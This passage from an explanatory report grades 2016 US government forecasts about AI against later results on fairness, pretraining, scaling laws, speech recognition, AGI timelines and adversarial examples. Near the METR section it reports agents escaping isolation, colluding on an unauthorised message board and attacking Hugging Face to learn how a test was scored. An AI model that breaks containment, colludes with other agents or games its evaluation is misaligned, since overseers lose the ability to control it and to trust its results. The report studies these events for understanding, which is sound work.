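Supporters of the data remedy can fairly answer that labels are data too. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves wrote that "we must change the data we feed the algorithm". They needed better labels but no new statistical technique. Better information about individuals can also help. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), language models recommended different mortgage rates for otherwise identical Black and white applicants, but the differences became smaller and less frequent when the models received more financial details.

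The conflict between definitions of fairness also leaves room for compromise. Chouldechova calculated that equalising the false positive rates for COMPAS while keeping PPV equal would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. Allowing PPV to differ slightly between groups makes many other combinations of error rates possible. One way to do this is to set a different threshold for each group, but then two people with the same score could be treated differently because of their race. Data can show how many errors of each kind an option would produce, but someone still has to decide which errors are worse.

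The argument about labels is sound, but it gives "better data" a much broader meaning than most people who recommended it seem to have meant. A public dataset of medical costs for every patient in the United States would have satisfied both the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Center for Data Innovation, but a program trained on it would still have underestimated Black patients' needs. For the same reason, there is a limit to what lawmakers can achieve by requiring good data.

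The White House report, IBM and the Center for Data Innovation had all recognised problems besides a lack of good data. NSCAI's summary left these out, so its version of the remedy is the weakest.

| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| A program can be biased against a small group even when its data represent the population (White House report) | Held |
| A program trained on biased past decisions could perpetuate the bias (White House report) | Held |
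| Biased results often come from a lack of good data, and releasing robust datasets would help (Computer & Communications Industry Association) | Partly held |
| Reducing bias also requires research on how to define fairness (IBM) | Held |
| "Public datasets could remedy bias" (NSCAI's summary) | Partly held for gaps in the data; wrong for badly chosen labels and conflicting definitions |

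## Was deep learning confined to narrow tasks and labelled data?

Better labels can correct a program that predicts the wrong thing, but someone has to provide them. In 2016, American officials and their advisers thought that a deep network usually needed many labelled examples and, once trained, could do only one kind of task.

The National Science and Technology Council described narrow AI, in a footnote to the White House report, as a set of separate problems that researchers solved with different methods. The apparent need for new methods each time "has made it infeasible to 'generalize' a single Narrow AI solution". JASON called the lack of large labelled datasets perhaps the biggest obstacle to using deep learning in a new application, and advised the Defense Department to label its own data. It also wrote that deep learning was "not the only or final answer" and would probably become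 one component of hybrid systems.

The Strategic Plan said that image recognition systems needed thousands of labelled examples and did poorly on cluttered scenes, and that speech recognition systems could not handle noise, heavy accents or children's speech. Two years later IBM wrote that narrow AI worked well for "a small number of large-data tasks", but that industry had many tasks with little data. For example, a factory might have only a handful of pictures of a rare defect.

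Most of these statements described the technology of the time, and JASON wrote that networks depended on labelled data "today". IBM's comment appeared in October 2018, when researchers were already publishing the methods that would make it outdated.

### Training on text that nobody has labelled

JASON itself had described the main method of training without labelled data. In discussing how to cope with small datasets, the panel explained that a network can learn a model of language by reading a sentence one word at a time and predicting the next word. The text contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it. Researchers now call this self-supervised pretraining.

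For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, the error that training reduces is

L = −(1/n) × [ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

Each p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, given all the tokens before it. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes add much more. Perplexity, the measure OpenAI linked to unwritten reasoning, is e raised to the power L.

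A model needs more than grammar to predict the next word accurately. The next word in a chemistry textbook may depend on which gas a reaction produces, and the next word in a French translation depends on the English sentence above it. Training on enough text therefore teaches a network some chemistry and some translation, although nobody set either as a task.

JASON thought methods of this kind could replace labelled data "in special cases". It had in mind recurrent networks, which read words one at a time and are slow to train. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network that processes all the words of a training passage at once. This suits graphics chips, so developers could train on far more text.

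In June 2018 OpenAI trained a transformer on about 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it by training it further on a much smaller labelled dataset for each task. The model beat the previous best results on 9 of 12 language tasks. Google's BERT, which learned by filling in missing words, followed in October.

Researchers already did something similar with images. JASON called it standard practice to train a network on a large public collection, freeze the layers that detect features, and retrain the last few layers on a small dataset. But the large collection had 1.2 million images labelled by people. In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP learned from 400 million pictures and their online captions. It matched a well-known older network on that collection's test without using any of the labelled training images.

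Deep learning also got better at handling cluttered scenes. In 2023 Meta released Segment Anything, a model that can outline the objects in a crowded picture, including kinds that were not in its training data. Meta trained it on more than a billion outlines. People drew some of the first ones by hand, but earlier versions of the model produced about 99% of the final set.

### Learning from a few examples

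OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, often needed no fine-tuning. A user could write a few examples in the prompt, such as three customer complaints, each followed by the department that should handle it, and then add a fourth complaint. The model would continue the pattern by naming a department. Its parameters stayed the same, and the examples were simply more text on which the prediction depended:

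p(answer | examples, new question)

GPT-3 scored 64% on a test of trivia questions when given no examples, 68% when given one and 71% when given several dozen. One general model could now attempt thousands of tasks for which nobody had collected a dataset, which was what IBM had asked for.

The Strategic Plan's contrast with people, who can learn from a few examples, still partly holds. Networks can now learn a new task from a few examples, but only after much more general experience than a person needs. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. The task force made a similar point about AlphaGo, noting that a person would need hundreds of years to play as many games of Go as it had trained on.

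Labelled data also remained important. In 2022 OpenAI fine-tuned models on answers that people had written or ranked. People preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The fine-tuning used tens of thousands of labelled examples, a tiny amount compared with the text used in pretraining.

### Why companies kept making models larger

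Pretraining removed the limit on labelled data, but companies still needed a reason to spend huge sums on it. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers provided one when they found that the next-word error falls in a regular way as models grow. If data and computing power are plentiful, the error of a model with N parameters is roughly

L = (c/N)^0.076

where c is a constant. This is a power law, so each doubling of N reduces the error by the same proportion. Here 2^−0.076 is about 0.95, so doubling the model's size cuts the error by about 5%, and a model ten times as large has an error about 16% lower. The researchers found similar laws for the amount of data and of computing power.

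DeepMind refined this in 2022 with a formula that includes the number of training tokens, D:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, since nobody can predict every word. Enlarging only the model eventually stops helping because the term B/D^0.28 doesn't shrink unless the data grow as well. DeepMind tested this by training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed an earlier model that was four times as large but was trained on about a fifth as much text. The two models took similar computing power to train.

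JASON correctly wrote that network size, dataset size and hardware speed must all increase together, and that doubling the first two would quadruple the training time. But it assumed that developers would train for no more than two weeks on 8 to 16 graphics chips, and estimated that training needed 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ operations. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, some 300 times the top of that range. Companies got past the limit by buying thousands of chips.

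The scaling laws summarise experimental results, and nobody has derived them from a theory of language. Researchers can use them to forecast how well a model will predict text, but not which tasks it will be able to do. They found by testing GPT-3 that it could pick up a task from its prompt.

### The White House's three milestones

At the council's public workshops, officials asked researchers which milestones would suggest that general AI might be approaching. The researchers described three kinds, and the council recommended that its AI subcommittee watch for them and report on them to senior officials. This was a sensible way to check whether the council's view of narrow AI was going out of date.

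The third answer, progress on specific problems such as transfer learning, came true first. The council's example was a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then learn much more quickly to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian. In November 2016, a month after the White House report came out, Google researchers described a single network they had trained to translate between Japanese and English and between Korean and English. It could also translate between Japanese and Korean, although its training contained no examples of that pair.

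This was transfer within one kind of task. In 2019 researchers showed that transfer between languages also worked for other tasks. They fine-tuned a multilingual version of BERT on labelled examples in one language, and it could then do the same task in several more. By 2023 GPT-4 could translate Chinese into French and write poems in Russian, but it had read a lot of text in all three languages, so we can't tell from these abilities alone how much it had carried over from English. The earlier experiments are better evidence of transfer because the labelled examples came from only one language.

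Another group of researchers had expected progress to come from unifying separate methods. The council said the milestone would be a single method for a range of applications that had previously required several. In 2019 Google trained one transformer to translate, summarise, answer questions and classify sentences by treating each task as turning one text into another. In 2022 DeepMind's Gato used a single set of parameters for 604 tasks, including captioning images, playing video games and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Gato was mediocre at many of them, but the milestone concerned how many applications one method could handle. Developers had met it for language by about 2020 and for a mixture of text, images and actions by 2022.

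The remaining answer was success at "broader, less structured tasks". Chatbots could already do this in written work by 2023, when one system could draft a contract, explain a poem and correct a program. But the council's example was a robot as capable as a person at the full range of routine housecleaning, and no company has publicly demonstrated such a robot.

Robots are much closer to being able to clean a whole house than they were in 2016. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. In October 2025 another company, 1X, began taking orders for a household robot, and planned for its staff to control the robot remotely during chores it had not learned. Robots in 2026 can do many separate chores and factory jobs, sometimes very reliably. Cleaning a whole house also involves dealing with wet floors,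 fragile ornaments and stairs, and judging what the residents would consider rubbish.

Robotics is difficult partly because data is still scarce. Developers of language models could use trillions of words that people had already written, but nobody had recorded the forces and movements involved in tasks such as scrubbing a bath. Robot companies have to collect much of this data themselves, although pretraining on text and video reduces how much they need.

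| Milestone | When developers met it |
|---|---|
| Transfer to new tasks | 2016 for new pairs of languages; 2019 for other language tasks; Russian poetry by 2023 |
| One method that replaces several | About 2020 for language; 2022 for text, images and actions together |
| Broader, less structured tasks | By 2023 for written work; the housecleaning robot has not arrived |

### Can machines understand accents, noise and children?

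The Strategic Plan made two claims about speech that are hard to reconcile. The task force listed speech recognition among the tasks at which AI had surpassed people, and dated this to 2015. It also wrote that systems could recognise fluent English in quiet surroundings but "cannot deal with" noisy, heavily accented or children's speech.

The second claim was more accurate. The task force's evidence for the first was a paper on Deep Speech 2, a system from the Chinese company Baidu. The system beat human transcribers on some recordings of people reading clearly, but did worse than them on noisy recordings and most accents.

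Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate:

(wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

If someone says ten words and the program gets one wrong and adds one that nobody said, the word error rate is 20%. The rate can exceed 100% if the program adds enough extra words.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, measured nine open models on about 43,000 recordings. These are the error rates by accent for OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3, released in 2023, and for the newer Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba:

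| Accent | Whisper-large-v3 | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| Australian | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| American | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| English | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| African | 13.0% | 8.0% |
| Indian | 19.0% | 7.8% |

The newer model is useful for every accent in the table, though its highest error rate is still nearly twice its lowest. Larger models weren't always more accurate. Whisper's medium-sized version had an error rate of 13.2% on Indian accents, lower than the large version's. About half of the large version's errors were words it had added, and it sometimes repeated "the 1st day of" over and over.

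Noise is also less of a problem than it was. On a second set of recordings, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's error rate rose from 4.7% to only 7.4% when Ginjala and colleagues added noise as loud as the speech. But noise can affect speakers unequally. With quieter noise, the same model's error rate on Indian accents rose from 7.8% to 11.3%, while its rate on Canadian accents fell slightly. In the second set, all nine models made the most errors on Black Americans' speech. Everyone in the study was reading or responding to prompts, so the results may not apply to people talking over each other in a kitchen.

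Age makes little consistent difference among adults. People aged 46 to 65 had the highest error rate of any age group with Whisper-large-v3 (11.4%) and the lowest with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (2.8%). Young children are much harder to recognise. Li (2026), in *Age-Aware Adapter Tuning for Children's Speech Recognition*, took a model from the chipmaker Nvidia with 600 million parameters and measured its errors before and after fine-tuning on 288 hours of children's speech:

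| Age | Before fine-tuning | With the best fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 58% | About 37% |
| 5–7 | 34% | About 15% |
| 8–11 | 15% | About 8% |
| 12 and over (single words only) | 41% | About 4% |

The groups did different speaking tasks, so the differences between them aren't due to age alone. The improvement within each group is more informative. Li left the original parameters unchanged and trained small added layers. The first set of layers, which all the children shared, had about 6 million parameters and accounted for most of the gain. Separate layers for each age group reduced the overall error rate only from 12.5% to 12.3%.

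Other recent results show how much fine-tuning helps. DrivenData's *On Top of Pasketti*, a 2026 competition that supplied Li's recordings, attracted more than 800 participants. The best word-recognition entries more than halved the error rate of the best existing model for children's speech. Most of their developers had fine-tuned Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. The organisers described the error rates as interim, with tests on new recordings still to come.

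A shortage of labelled data still limits progress here. *KIRA* (2026), which describes a system for screening children's reading, reports that fine-tuning reduced an Nvidia model's error rate on one public collection from 13.9% to 8.8%. A version with about half as many parameters reached 8.95%, which suggests that more recordings would help more than a larger network. In Li's training data, only 27 of the 288 hours came from children aged three and four.

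Results are worst in the conditions the task force had in mind. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025), a review, cites results on recordings from cameras that children in English-speaking American families wore at home. Error rates were 21% to 111% for the children, with the highest rates for the youngest, and 30% to 37% for the adults. The adults' rates suggest that home recordings are difficult whoever is speaking. The problem can be worse in other languages. In *Arabic Little STT* (2025), the best version of Whisper, without fine-tuning, had an error rate of 66% on Arabic-speaking children.

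### Did deep learning become part of hybrid systems?

The JASON panel thought that most powerful future systems would combine deep networks with other methods. Its model was AlphaGo, in which a deep network evaluates positions and a conventional program uses those evaluations to search through possible moves.

The best evidence for this prediction is how people now use language models. To find a recent fact or multiply two long numbers, a chatbot can write a search query or a short program. Ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the model's input. In mathematics, a model can write its proof in Lean, a language in which a separate program checks every step. In 2024 two DeepMind systems, one working with Lean and the other with a program that deduces facts about geometry, together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A proof checker fits JASON's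 suggestion that other components be given "supervisory roles" over the network.

But the network handles much more of the task than JASON expected. AlphaGo's programmers determined when the search would call the network, whereas a language model's own output usually determines when it uses a tool. In 2025, models from OpenAI and DeepMind each solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems in ordinary language, without a proof checker. A checker is still valuable for confirming long proofs that few people have time to read.

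JASON also used "hybrid" very loosely. Its examples included pairs of deep networks that train against each other, and by that standard almost any modern system would qualify. If a hybrid must combine deep learning with a different method, the prediction correctly described many of the systems people use, but it was wrong about where most of their ability would come from.

The panel's other hope was Bayesian models, which start from explicit assumptions and update them as evidence arrives. One of its examples was a program that recognises a handwritten character after seeing it once. Researchers wrote down how people form characters out of strokes, and the program then worked backwards from a picture to the strokes that probably made it:

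p(strokes | picture) ∝ p(picture | strokes) × p(strokes)

The last term contains the assumptions about which strokes are likely, and these take the place of thousands of labelled examples. JASON also cited a Bayesian system for detecting nuclear tests from seismic recordings. Its developers predicted that it would miss about 60% fewer events than the existing procedure.

Such models are still useful where data are scarce and experts know how the data arise. They did not become the general solution to learning from a few examples, because someone has to write new assumptions for each problem, and a pretrained network can often work without them. JASON also suggested combining the two approaches, by using a Bayesian model to generate artificial examples and training a deep network on them. TabPFN, a network for small tables of data that its developers described in *Nature* in 2025, was trained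 in much this way on millions of artificial datasets.

| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| It is infeasible to generalise a single narrow AI solution (White House report) | Held, then overtaken |
| Deep networks depend on large labelled datasets, except in special cases (JASON) | Held, then overtaken |
| Narrow AI works well for only a small number of tasks with a lot of data (IBM) | Held, then overtaken |
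| Image systems need thousands of labelled examples, and cluttered scenes easily confuse most of them (Strategic Plan) | Held, then overtaken |
| AI surpassed people at speech recognition in 2015 (Strategic Plan) | Partly held |
| Speech systems cannot deal with noise, heavy accents or children (Strategic Plan) | Held, then overtaken for noise and many accents; held for young children |
| Deep learning will probably become a component of hybrid systems (JASON) | Partly held |
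| Bayesian models remain fruitful and can need much less data (JASON) | Held |

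## Was human-level AI decades away, and could policy wait?

By 2023 developers had met most of the milestones that researchers had described to White House officials as signs of approaching general AI. The National Science and Technology Council had expected general AI itself to take much longer, and had argued that worries about machines smarter than people need not affect policy yet.

### What the forecasts said

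Readers of the White House report could come away with different dates, depending on the page:

- In the cover letter, dated 12 October 2016, President Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years.
- In the main text, the National Science and Technology Council reported a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades", and agreed with them.
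- In a footnote to that sentence, it wrote that expert opinion ranged from 2030 to centuries away.
- In a later chapter, it cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought general AI at least 50% likely by 2040.

If some experts expected general AI in 2030, there was no consensus that it was at least two decades off. But the council's view was common in 2016. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, included several similar views in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, its selection of that year's public comments. A group of AI researchers within the Association for Computing Machinery wrote that superhuman general intelligence was decades away and might never come. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, thought it unlikely in the near term.

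JASON saw "no present signs" of a revolution in general AI like the one in deep learning, and thought the new techniques might affect general AI only modestly. It quoted Stanford's AI100 panel, which had found that nobody had built machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to in the near future. Terry Bollinger, Respondent 49 in the Office of Science and Technology Policy's collection of comments, wrote that AI systems lacked "the attention span or coherency to plot anything beyond well-defined local tasks" and that researchers had no real idea what it would take to change this.

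### Did experts think it "very unlikely"?

In the survey the council cited, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 50% chance by 2040 and a 10% chance by 2022, but the council left out the second figure. Many of the 170 respondents had attended conferences on general AI, so they were probably more optimistic than the field as a whole.

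Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues later ran larger surveys of people who had published at leading AI conferences. The researchers asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a harder standard to meet.

| Survey | Respondents | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 2022 | 2040 |
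| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 |

In all three surveys, the typical respondent expected general AI to take decades but gave it at least a 10% chance within about a decade. Holdren and Smith's "very unlikely" was therefore a stronger claim than the experts made. In effect, the council presented a middle estimate as the earliest plausible date.

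The surveys are unreliable evidence about when general AI will arrive. The 2023 survey's estimated date for a 50% chance of it was 13 years earlier than the one Grace's group had obtained a year before. The group also asked some respondents when machines would be able to take over every occupation, instead of every task. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, but the combined answer for occupations was a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than for tasks.

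### How to score a forecast that falls due in 2036

"Very unlikely" is not a number, so scoring it requires a choice. A reasonable reading is 5%. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. The possible scores for Holdren and Smith and for two less confident forecasters are:

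| Forecast | If general AI arrives by October 2036 | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the real probability is q, a forecaster can expect an average score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when the forecast equals the real probability, so forecasters gain nothing by exaggerating. A 5% forecast scores better on average than a 20% forecast if the real probability is below 12.5%, and better than a 50% forecast if it is below 27.5%.

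A single outcome won't show whether 5% was a sensible forecast, because events with a 5% chance do happen one time in twenty. General AI arriving by the deadline would also be stronger evidence against the forecast than its absence would be in favour. If it arrives, someone who said 50% will have given that result ten times the probability that someone who said 5% did (0.5 ÷ 0.05). If it doesn't, the person who said 5% will have given that result only 1.9 times the probability that the other did (0.95 ÷ 0.5). Holdren and Smith could therefore turn out right without having shown much foresight. The outcome won't be known until October 2036 unless general AI arrives sooner.

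The council did cite evidence on how reliable such forecasts are. A review of technology forecasts from the previous 50 years had found that those looking more than ten years ahead were "rarely better than coin-flips". Another review covered 95 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, and the council wrote that most of them had put general AI within the next 20 years. The council also mentioned the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, though it took 40.

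This record gives some support to a low probability of general AI within 20 years. Someone who had predicted every year from 1950 to 2006 that it would not arrive within 20 years would have been right all 57 times. That person would still have learned nothing about AI and would have had no way to tell when the prediction was about to fail. The council used the record only against optimists, but if long-range forecasts are mostly unreliable, we should also doubt confident forecasts that something will not happen.

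Half of the 20 years has passed. If the 5% chance was spread evenly over the period, the chance for the second half is about 2.5% (1 − √0.95). One way to judge the forecast before 2036 is to ask whether 2.5% is still believable.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measure of progress towards the coherence that Bollinger thought was missing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs, and the model may be much faster. METR's original method was to have a model attempt many tasks and fit a curve of this form to the results:

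chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the model has a 50% chance of success on an 8-hour task and an 80% chance on a 2-hour task. A model with a long 50% horizon can therefore still be unreliable on much shorter tasks.

METR first reported in March 2025 that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (METR, 2026). The longest horizon was then about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with about 3.3 times a year at the earlier rate.

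A working year is roughly 2,000 hours, or a little over six doublings from 27 hours. If the trend continued, models would reach year-long tasks in late 2028 at the new rate and in mid-2030 at the old one, both well before October 2036.

There are good reasons not to rely on this calculation. In the January 2026 version of the test, people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and METR estimated the rest. The uncertainty for individual models is also large. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast from that January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, METR estimated that a new Anthropic model had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66, and Cotra, who works at METR, decided that the forecast had been much too low. November's figure of 27 hours was close to the forecast, although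 the comparison is rough because the tasks had changed.

Most of the tasks also involve software and have answers that a program can check. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had clearly accelerated since companies began training models to reason in 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. METR's new tests support that warning. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

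*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from models' benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the real figure at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. From Naam's numbers, the real horizons work out to only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam acknowledges possible objections, including that some tasks people give AI at work may be impossible.

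A 33-fold gap is only five doublings, which would take between one and a half and three years at METR's two rates. The bigger problem for forecasts of short timelines is Naam's finding that OpenAI's real horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts predicted. If that continues, the gap will keep widening.

Even so, Bollinger's description is out of date. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalled that sceptical computer scientists used to say they would worry once AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

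Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. The plotting went well beyond a local task, but its aim still came from the test they had been given, so it isn't clear evidence of the self-sustaining goals that AI100 referred to.

### How far away is general AI now?

Much of the present disagreement is about whether AI will speed up AI research. METR spent three months studying this inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarised METR's main finding as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase.

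Outsiders can't check this properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The National Science and Technology Council had warned in 2016 that competition might make companies more secretive and progress harder to monitor.

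Progress can speed up without continuing to accelerate. Suppose the first round of improvements takes 12 months. If each new round takes 30% less time than the one before, because better models do more of the work, five rounds take about 33 months. If each takes 30% more time, because the easy discoveries have gone or there aren't enough chips for experiments, five rounds take about nine years. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. A shortage of chips could still hinder that acceleration.

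The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI progress to accelerate. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind because AI had struggled with high school math competitions in 2024 but has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours.

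The philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful new questions in mathematics. Patel answers that AI companies hardly need it to, because they want methods that make models better, and testing large numbers of ideas is a good way to find them. This argument is persuasive for the parts of AI research that have a clear measure of success, but METR's failed evaluation designs suggest that other parts lack one.

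In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a 10–20% chance that a fixed supply of chips will be enough for AI to improve itself past every human expert within about three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) disagree with Patel on a different point. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they consider AI transformative but argue that its effects will be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by its capabilities. If they are right, general AI could arrive before 2036, and the council could lose its bet, without most workplaces having changed much.

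Erdil, the sceptic in his debate, gives at least a 10% chance to an event more demanding than general AI, in less than a third of the time remaining. That is at least four times the 2.5% that Holdren and Smith's forecast leaves. People who debate AI timelines in public aren't a random sample of experts, and they could all be wrong. But very few people who follow the subject closely would now defend 2.5%, so the forecast looks overconfident, though it may still come true.

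### Were the right policies the same either way?

The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not these fears were justified. It said the best preparation was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems while funding research on longer-term ones.

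This argument doesn't depend on the forecast being right. If one policy is best whatever the future holds, a government doesn't need to know how likely each future is. Suppose a measure costs c and would prevent a share r of a loss L, but only if dangerous AI arrives early, which has probability p. The measure is worthwhile if

p × r × L > c

If a measure costs 1 and prevents a tenth of a loss of 100, it is worth adopting only if p is above 10%. The government should then adopt it if the probability is 20% and reject it if it is 5%, so the forecast matters. The council was in effect saying that no measure available in 2016 depended on the forecast in this way, because every useful one, such as better computer security, either paid for itself by reducing present risks or cost as little as a research grant.

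That was a strong case in 2016. An expensive measure such as a pause in AI development would have prevented little, because nobody knew which kind of system would be dangerous. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, agreed with the council that immediate action should be the same either way. In *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (Bundy, 2017), he praised the council's report because it "wisely ignores" the idea that machines will surpass and replace people. This wasn't quite accurate, since the council had discussed the idea and recommended research and monitoring.

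MIRI's support is more significant, because MIRI took the danger much more seriously than Bundy did. It called the council's recommendations on general AI reasonable, and its own comment had advised against broad regulation, partly because experts were so uncertain about the future. Bostrom's institute at Oxford had asked for research on four problems, such as how to stop a system from resisting interruption. The council's advice was compatible with what both institutes had recommended.

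The argument's weakness is that it covers only the near to medium term, so it assumes the government will have time to change course later. Obama made this assumption explicit in an interview with *Wired*. He thought it prudent to watch for signs of general AI, and expected that over "three decades, five decades" later generations would see it coming and work out what to do. But some preparations, such as treaties, new legal powers and the training of specialists, take many years. A government that waits for clear signs before starting them will be ready only if general AI arrives after they are finished, so the arrival date did matter to policy.

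MIRI had already suggested that governments prepare by encouraging AI developers in different countries to cooperate, so that they wouldn't race each other. Cooperation is easier to arrange before a race starts.

Today the best policy depends on the timeline. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year if nobody slows down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He therefore wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until security and alignment have caught up. Kokotajlo also wants a substantial slowdown, while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. A pause now would delay useful products and add little safety if general AI is 30 years away, but it could be the only way to finish the safety work in time if general AI is one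 year away. Proposals to cap model capabilities involve the same choice.

Other measures still make sense on any timeline. Kapoor and colleagues want society to become more resilient to the harm AI may do, which would help whether change is fast or slow. Naam, who doubts the fastest forecasts, wants AI companies to publish more data about their internal use of AI, and people who believe those forecasts should want this too. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a global treaty on superintelligence. The council was right that such policies exist and that a government should start with them, but they no longer make up nearly all the policies a government should consider.

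| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| Machines with broad, human-level intelligence are "very unlikely" within 20 years (White House report) | Not yet due |
| Experts agree that general AI is at least decades away (White House report) | Partly held as a description of expert opinion; not yet due as a forecast |
| There are no present signs of a revolution in general AI (JASON) | Held, then overtaken |
| Recent advances in AI may affect general AI only modestly (JASON) | Wrong, though hedged |
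| Machines with self-sustaining long-term goals do not exist and are unlikely in the near future (AI100, quoted by JASON) | Held |
| AI systems cannot plot anything beyond well-defined local tasks (Bollinger) | Held, then overtaken |
| Concerns about superintelligence should have little impact on current policy, because the right policies are almost the same either way (White House report) | Partly held |

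## Could neural networks be made reliable enough to verify?

Anyone who wants to put AI in an aircraft or a weapon needs to know how often it will fail. JASON told the Defense Department that deep learning was weak on what engineers call the "ilities", which include reliability, verifiability and attackability, and that this weakness might be permanent.

The JASON panel borrowed three stages from the software engineer Mary Shaw, who wrote in 1990 that a field begins as a craft, becomes a commercial trade that relies on rules of thumb, and ends as professional engineering based on science. JASON put deep learning early in the commercial stage. The National Science and Technology Council used the same stages in the White House report and hoped AI would mature as other fields had. JASON was less hopeful because "the very nature" of deep networks might hinder that progress.

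One of the two reasons it gave was that neural networks have a large number of learned parameters. Ordinary software engineering has no way to check these parameters, and they can make two networks trained for the same job disagree on unusual inputs.

The other reason was the shape of the data. A picture described by three million numbers is a point in a space of three million dimensions. Most points in that space look like static, and pictures of animals occupy thin, intricately folded regions. Nobody can draw the borders between these regions, so a network may get some of them wrong without anyone noticing. JASON concluded that "there will always be pockets which are misclassified", and that such mistakes were tolerable in some commercial products but probably not in defence.

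### The panda and the gibbon

JASON took its example from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A Google network identified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. The researchers added a faint pattern that looks like noise, and the network then called the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. To a person, the two pictures look the same. The formula for the altered picture is

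x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

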